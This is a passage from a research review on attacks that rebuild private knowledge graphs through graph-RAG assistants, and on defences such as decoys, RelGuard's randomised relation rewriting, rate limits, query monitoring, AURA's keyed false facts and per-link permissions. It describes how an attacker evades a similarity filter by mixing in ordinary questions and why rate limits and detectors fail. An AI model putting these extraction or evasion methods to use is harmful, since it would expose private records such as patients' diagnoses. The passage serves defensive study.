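The table shows the F1 scores, in per cent, from Fu and colleagues' repeat of Song and colleagues' attack on three other graph systems with GPT-4o-mini. A link counted only if the attacker also identified the type of relation correctly. The last two columns are for RelGuard, Fu and colleagues' defence, at a privacy setting of ε = 5.

| System | Collection | No defence | Identical identifiers | Decoys | RelGuard | Answer quality: no defence / RelGuard |
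|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 84.3 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 40.9 | 49.5 / 44.9 |
| PathRAG | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 72.7 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 37.9 | 55.4 / 52.4 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 68.5 | 67.6 | 64.0 | 19.6 | 70.5 / 61.5 |
| LightRAG | HotpotQA | 76.0 | 75.3 | 74.1 | 37.6 | 61.5 / 58.5 |
| PathRAG | HotpotQA | 67.8 | 63.4 | 67.2 | 36.2 | 64.5 / 60.9 |
| HippoRAG 2 | HotpotQA | 62.5 | 62.1 | 48.0 | 13.6 | 71.9 / 67.3 |

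Decoys had cut the F1 from 66.1 to 14.5 on Microsoft's GraphRAG. Here they lowered it by 14 points in one case and by less than 5 in the other five. The model may have found the true links in the source passages, which decoys don't change, but those passages were also available in the GraphRAG trials. It may also have remembered many of the links from Wikipedia, which would make decoys look less effective here than they would be on private data. An operator can't assume that decoys will work on its own software without testing them there.

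### Altering links before anyone asks

Gu and colleagues suggest rewiring selected links in the graph, so that even a perfect reconstruction would contain errors, but they did not test this. RelGuard, the closest approach anyone has tried, changes the source documents before the software builds a graph from them.

A language model extracts every link from the documents. For each link, it lists ten relations that would be plausible for the types of entity it connects, without using the true relation. For a person and a company, the list might include "works for", "founded" and "invests in". The software then either replaces the true relation with one from the list or removes the link, choosing at random in proportion to each option's weight. A replacement has weight exp(−εd/2), where d is its distance in meaning from the true relation, from 0 to 1, and removal has weight exp(−ελ/2). Finally,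 the software rewrites the documents to match the changed links.

Suppose the list includes the true relation and the other nine are each at a distance of 0.5. With ε = 5 and the standard λ of 1, the true relation has a weight of 1, each of the others 0.29, and removal 0.08. The software therefore keeps the true relation 27 per cent of the time, substitutes a false one 70 per cent and removes the link 2 per cent. A smaller ε makes the choice more random.

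This explains why RelGuard hides the kind of link much better than its existence. At ε = 5, attackers trying only to learn whether two entities were connected still reached an F1 between 45 and 84 per cent across two attacks. The formal guarantee has the same gap because it compares documents in which the same pairs of entities have different relations, so it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn about whether a pair is linked. Even for relations the limit is loose, since at ε = 5 an output can be 148 times as likely under one relation as under another with a very different meaning.

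Removing links seems to work better than falsifying them, as a missing link at least doesn't mislead the model. On LightRAG with the 2WikiMultiHopQA documents, Fu and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, which in the example above would raise the chance of removal from 2 to 21 per cent. The attacker's F1 score fell from 83.3 to 51.9 for detecting links and from 40.9 to 20.1 for identifying their kind, while answer quality rose from 44.9 to 46.4. In this one comparison, the standard setting of 1 therefore gave both weaker protection and worse answers.

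Answer quality fell surprisingly little, given how many relations the method falsifies. The answer to many of the questions is a name, and the rewritten sentence still contains both names. The answer may also have already been in the model's training data. A hospital could not rely on either of these conditions. If the software changed "is allergic to penicillin" to "takes penicillin", the assistant would give a doctor a fluent but false answer that could kill the patient.

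Gu and colleagues also propose making the search itself differentially private, so that its results would reveal almost nothing about any single link. Nobody appears to have tested this on a graph. It would have the same problem as private document retrieval, which can't reliably fetch any particular item.

### Watching questions over time

The rate limit that Song and colleagues tested allowed ten questions a minute. Their attacker needs at most ten questions per person, so the limit barely slows the attack. Questioning the system about all 50 targets would take 50 minutes. Even the 2,000 questions that Yang and colleagues used on the graph of twenty novels would take less than three and a half hours.

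The trial also included a rule that blocked a question if its similarity to another within a window of five was above 0.8. Similarity was the number of words the two questions shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The attacker got around this rule by mixing in ordinary questions. F1 stayed at 65.2, because the attacker can store each answer and doesn't need to ask about the same person twice in a row.

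A daily limit on questions would hinder an attacker who wants the whole graph more than one who is interested in individuals. At 50 questions a day, covering the twenty novels would take 40 days, but an attacker could still investigate five people a day at ten questions each, or about sixteen at three questions each.

Gu and colleagues propose software that would check a user's past questions for signs of a systematic search, in which each question is about an entity named in an earlier answer. This defence is also untested, and honest work can look much the same. A doctor on a ward round may ask about a patient, then about her medicine, then about another patient who takes it. If a hospital has 1,000 users and one of them is an attacker, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest users will produce about ten false alarms for one real case. It would also miss the attack on a single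 person, because that attack never moves on to a neighbouring entity.

The operator could instead count how much of the graph each user has seen in total. *Ctrl-G* (2026) applies a related idea to a different observer, the outside company that runs the language model. Whenever a hospital sends part of its graph to this company, the company could combine it with the parts it received earlier. Limiting each call separately does not prevent this, so *Ctrl-G* controls what successive calls reveal together. The same approach might work for users, but the paper does not address them.

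### False facts that only the owner can remove

In *Making Theft Useless*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) assume that the thief already has a copy of the graph, perhaps from a dishonest employee. Their system, AURA, plants plausible false facts in the graph, which authorised users can filter out with a secret key.

AURA first looks for the smallest set of nodes that touches every link, so that a few false facts can affect the whole graph. For each of these nodes, one model predicts plausible but false links, and a language model invents entities that copy the links of a real one. AURA then keeps whichever false link or entity changes a test system's answers the most. Every node and link carries an encrypted tag, and only someone with the key can tell from it whether the item is genuine or planted.

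In tests with four language models and four datasets, systems running on a stolen copy gave wrong answers to between 94 and 96 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly with the clean graph. Systems with the key gave the same answers as the original, and their response times rose by 1 to 14 per cent. Two standard anomaly detection methods together found only 5.5 per cent of the planted facts. A stronger method, unrealistically allowed to train on the clean graph, removed 20 per cent, but the stolen system still failed on 82 per cent of the questions.

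AURA offers no protection against the attacks in the earlier trials. The filter removes the false facts before the model writes its answer, so anyone who rebuilds the graph through the hospital's own assistant gets clean data. Wang and colleagues concede this but consider the risk low because such systems are used internally and because monitoring and rate limits would catch the many queries required. The trials by Song and colleagues give little support to the second reason, at least when the attacker wants only some of the links.

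The perfect score for authorised users also depends on the test system fetching everything relevant to a question before filtering out false links. Many graph systems instead fetch a fixed number of items, such as the ten highest-ranked links. If four of those ten were false, the doctor would get only six links after filtering and miss the four true ones that the false links had displaced.

The larger danger is that the filter fails. A software update might cause the system to ignore the tags, or a colleague might export the graph for a research project without the key. Honest users would then get the answers meant for the thief and couldn't tell from the answers that anything was wrong. A drug company might accept that risk to protect a graph that cost it millions, but the risk is much harder to justify for a hospital that uses the graph to treat patients.

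### Permissions at every step

These defences all try to control what an attacker does with links that the system will fetch. Access control instead limits what the system can fetch for each user, as it can for documents.

Software that searches a graph has to check permissions on every link it follows. Suppose Mrs Weber uses the patients' version of the assistant. She is allowed to see her own diagnosis, the name of her doctor and the fact that doctors treat atrial fibrillation with warfarin. If the software checks only the starting point of a search, it can move from her to Dr Roth and then to Mr Klein. Checking every link limits her to three of the six links in the small clinical graph, so she never learns that Mr Klein exists. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists a method called Retrieval Pivot that enforces authorisation at each step.

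*Ask Safely* (2025) applies permissions earlier, before the model writes a query. The model works from a description of the types of node and link in the graph, and the operator can leave out the types that a user may not see, much as Klisura and Rios recommend for tables and columns. This would hide a "takes part in trial" link from everyone outside the research team. The database would still have to check each record, because all patients have the same types of link and leaving out a type would hide it for all of them.

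The written descriptions in graph RAG need the same care. If a language model wrote the description of warfarin from many patients' files, the description may name Mr Klein even to users who aren't allowed to see the link between him and the drug. The regional summaries in Microsoft's GraphRAG can mix the records of hundreds of patients. The safest rule is to show a description or summary only to users who are allowed to read everything that went into it. That rule would withhold most summaries from most users, unless the operator produced a separate set for each role.

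*CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a firewall for ordinary RAG that examines a language model's internal activity to detect questions outside a user's role, such as a doctor asking about the hospital's revenue. Its AUC was above 0.909 in tests that included a medical dataset with four user roles. That is a good result for a detector, but a detector makes mistakes that a permission check in the database would not. The firewall could serve as a second layer where documents lack clear permissions.

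None of the reconstruction trials included permissions for individual users, so nobody has measured how much they would lower the F1. Permissions would not stop an attacker from guessing some hidden links from the visible ones, as Bouguerra and colleagues did with film genres. They also do little against someone whose job requires broad access, or anyone who steals that person's password. But a nurse whose account covers one ward could rebuild only that ward's part of the graph, however many questions she asked.
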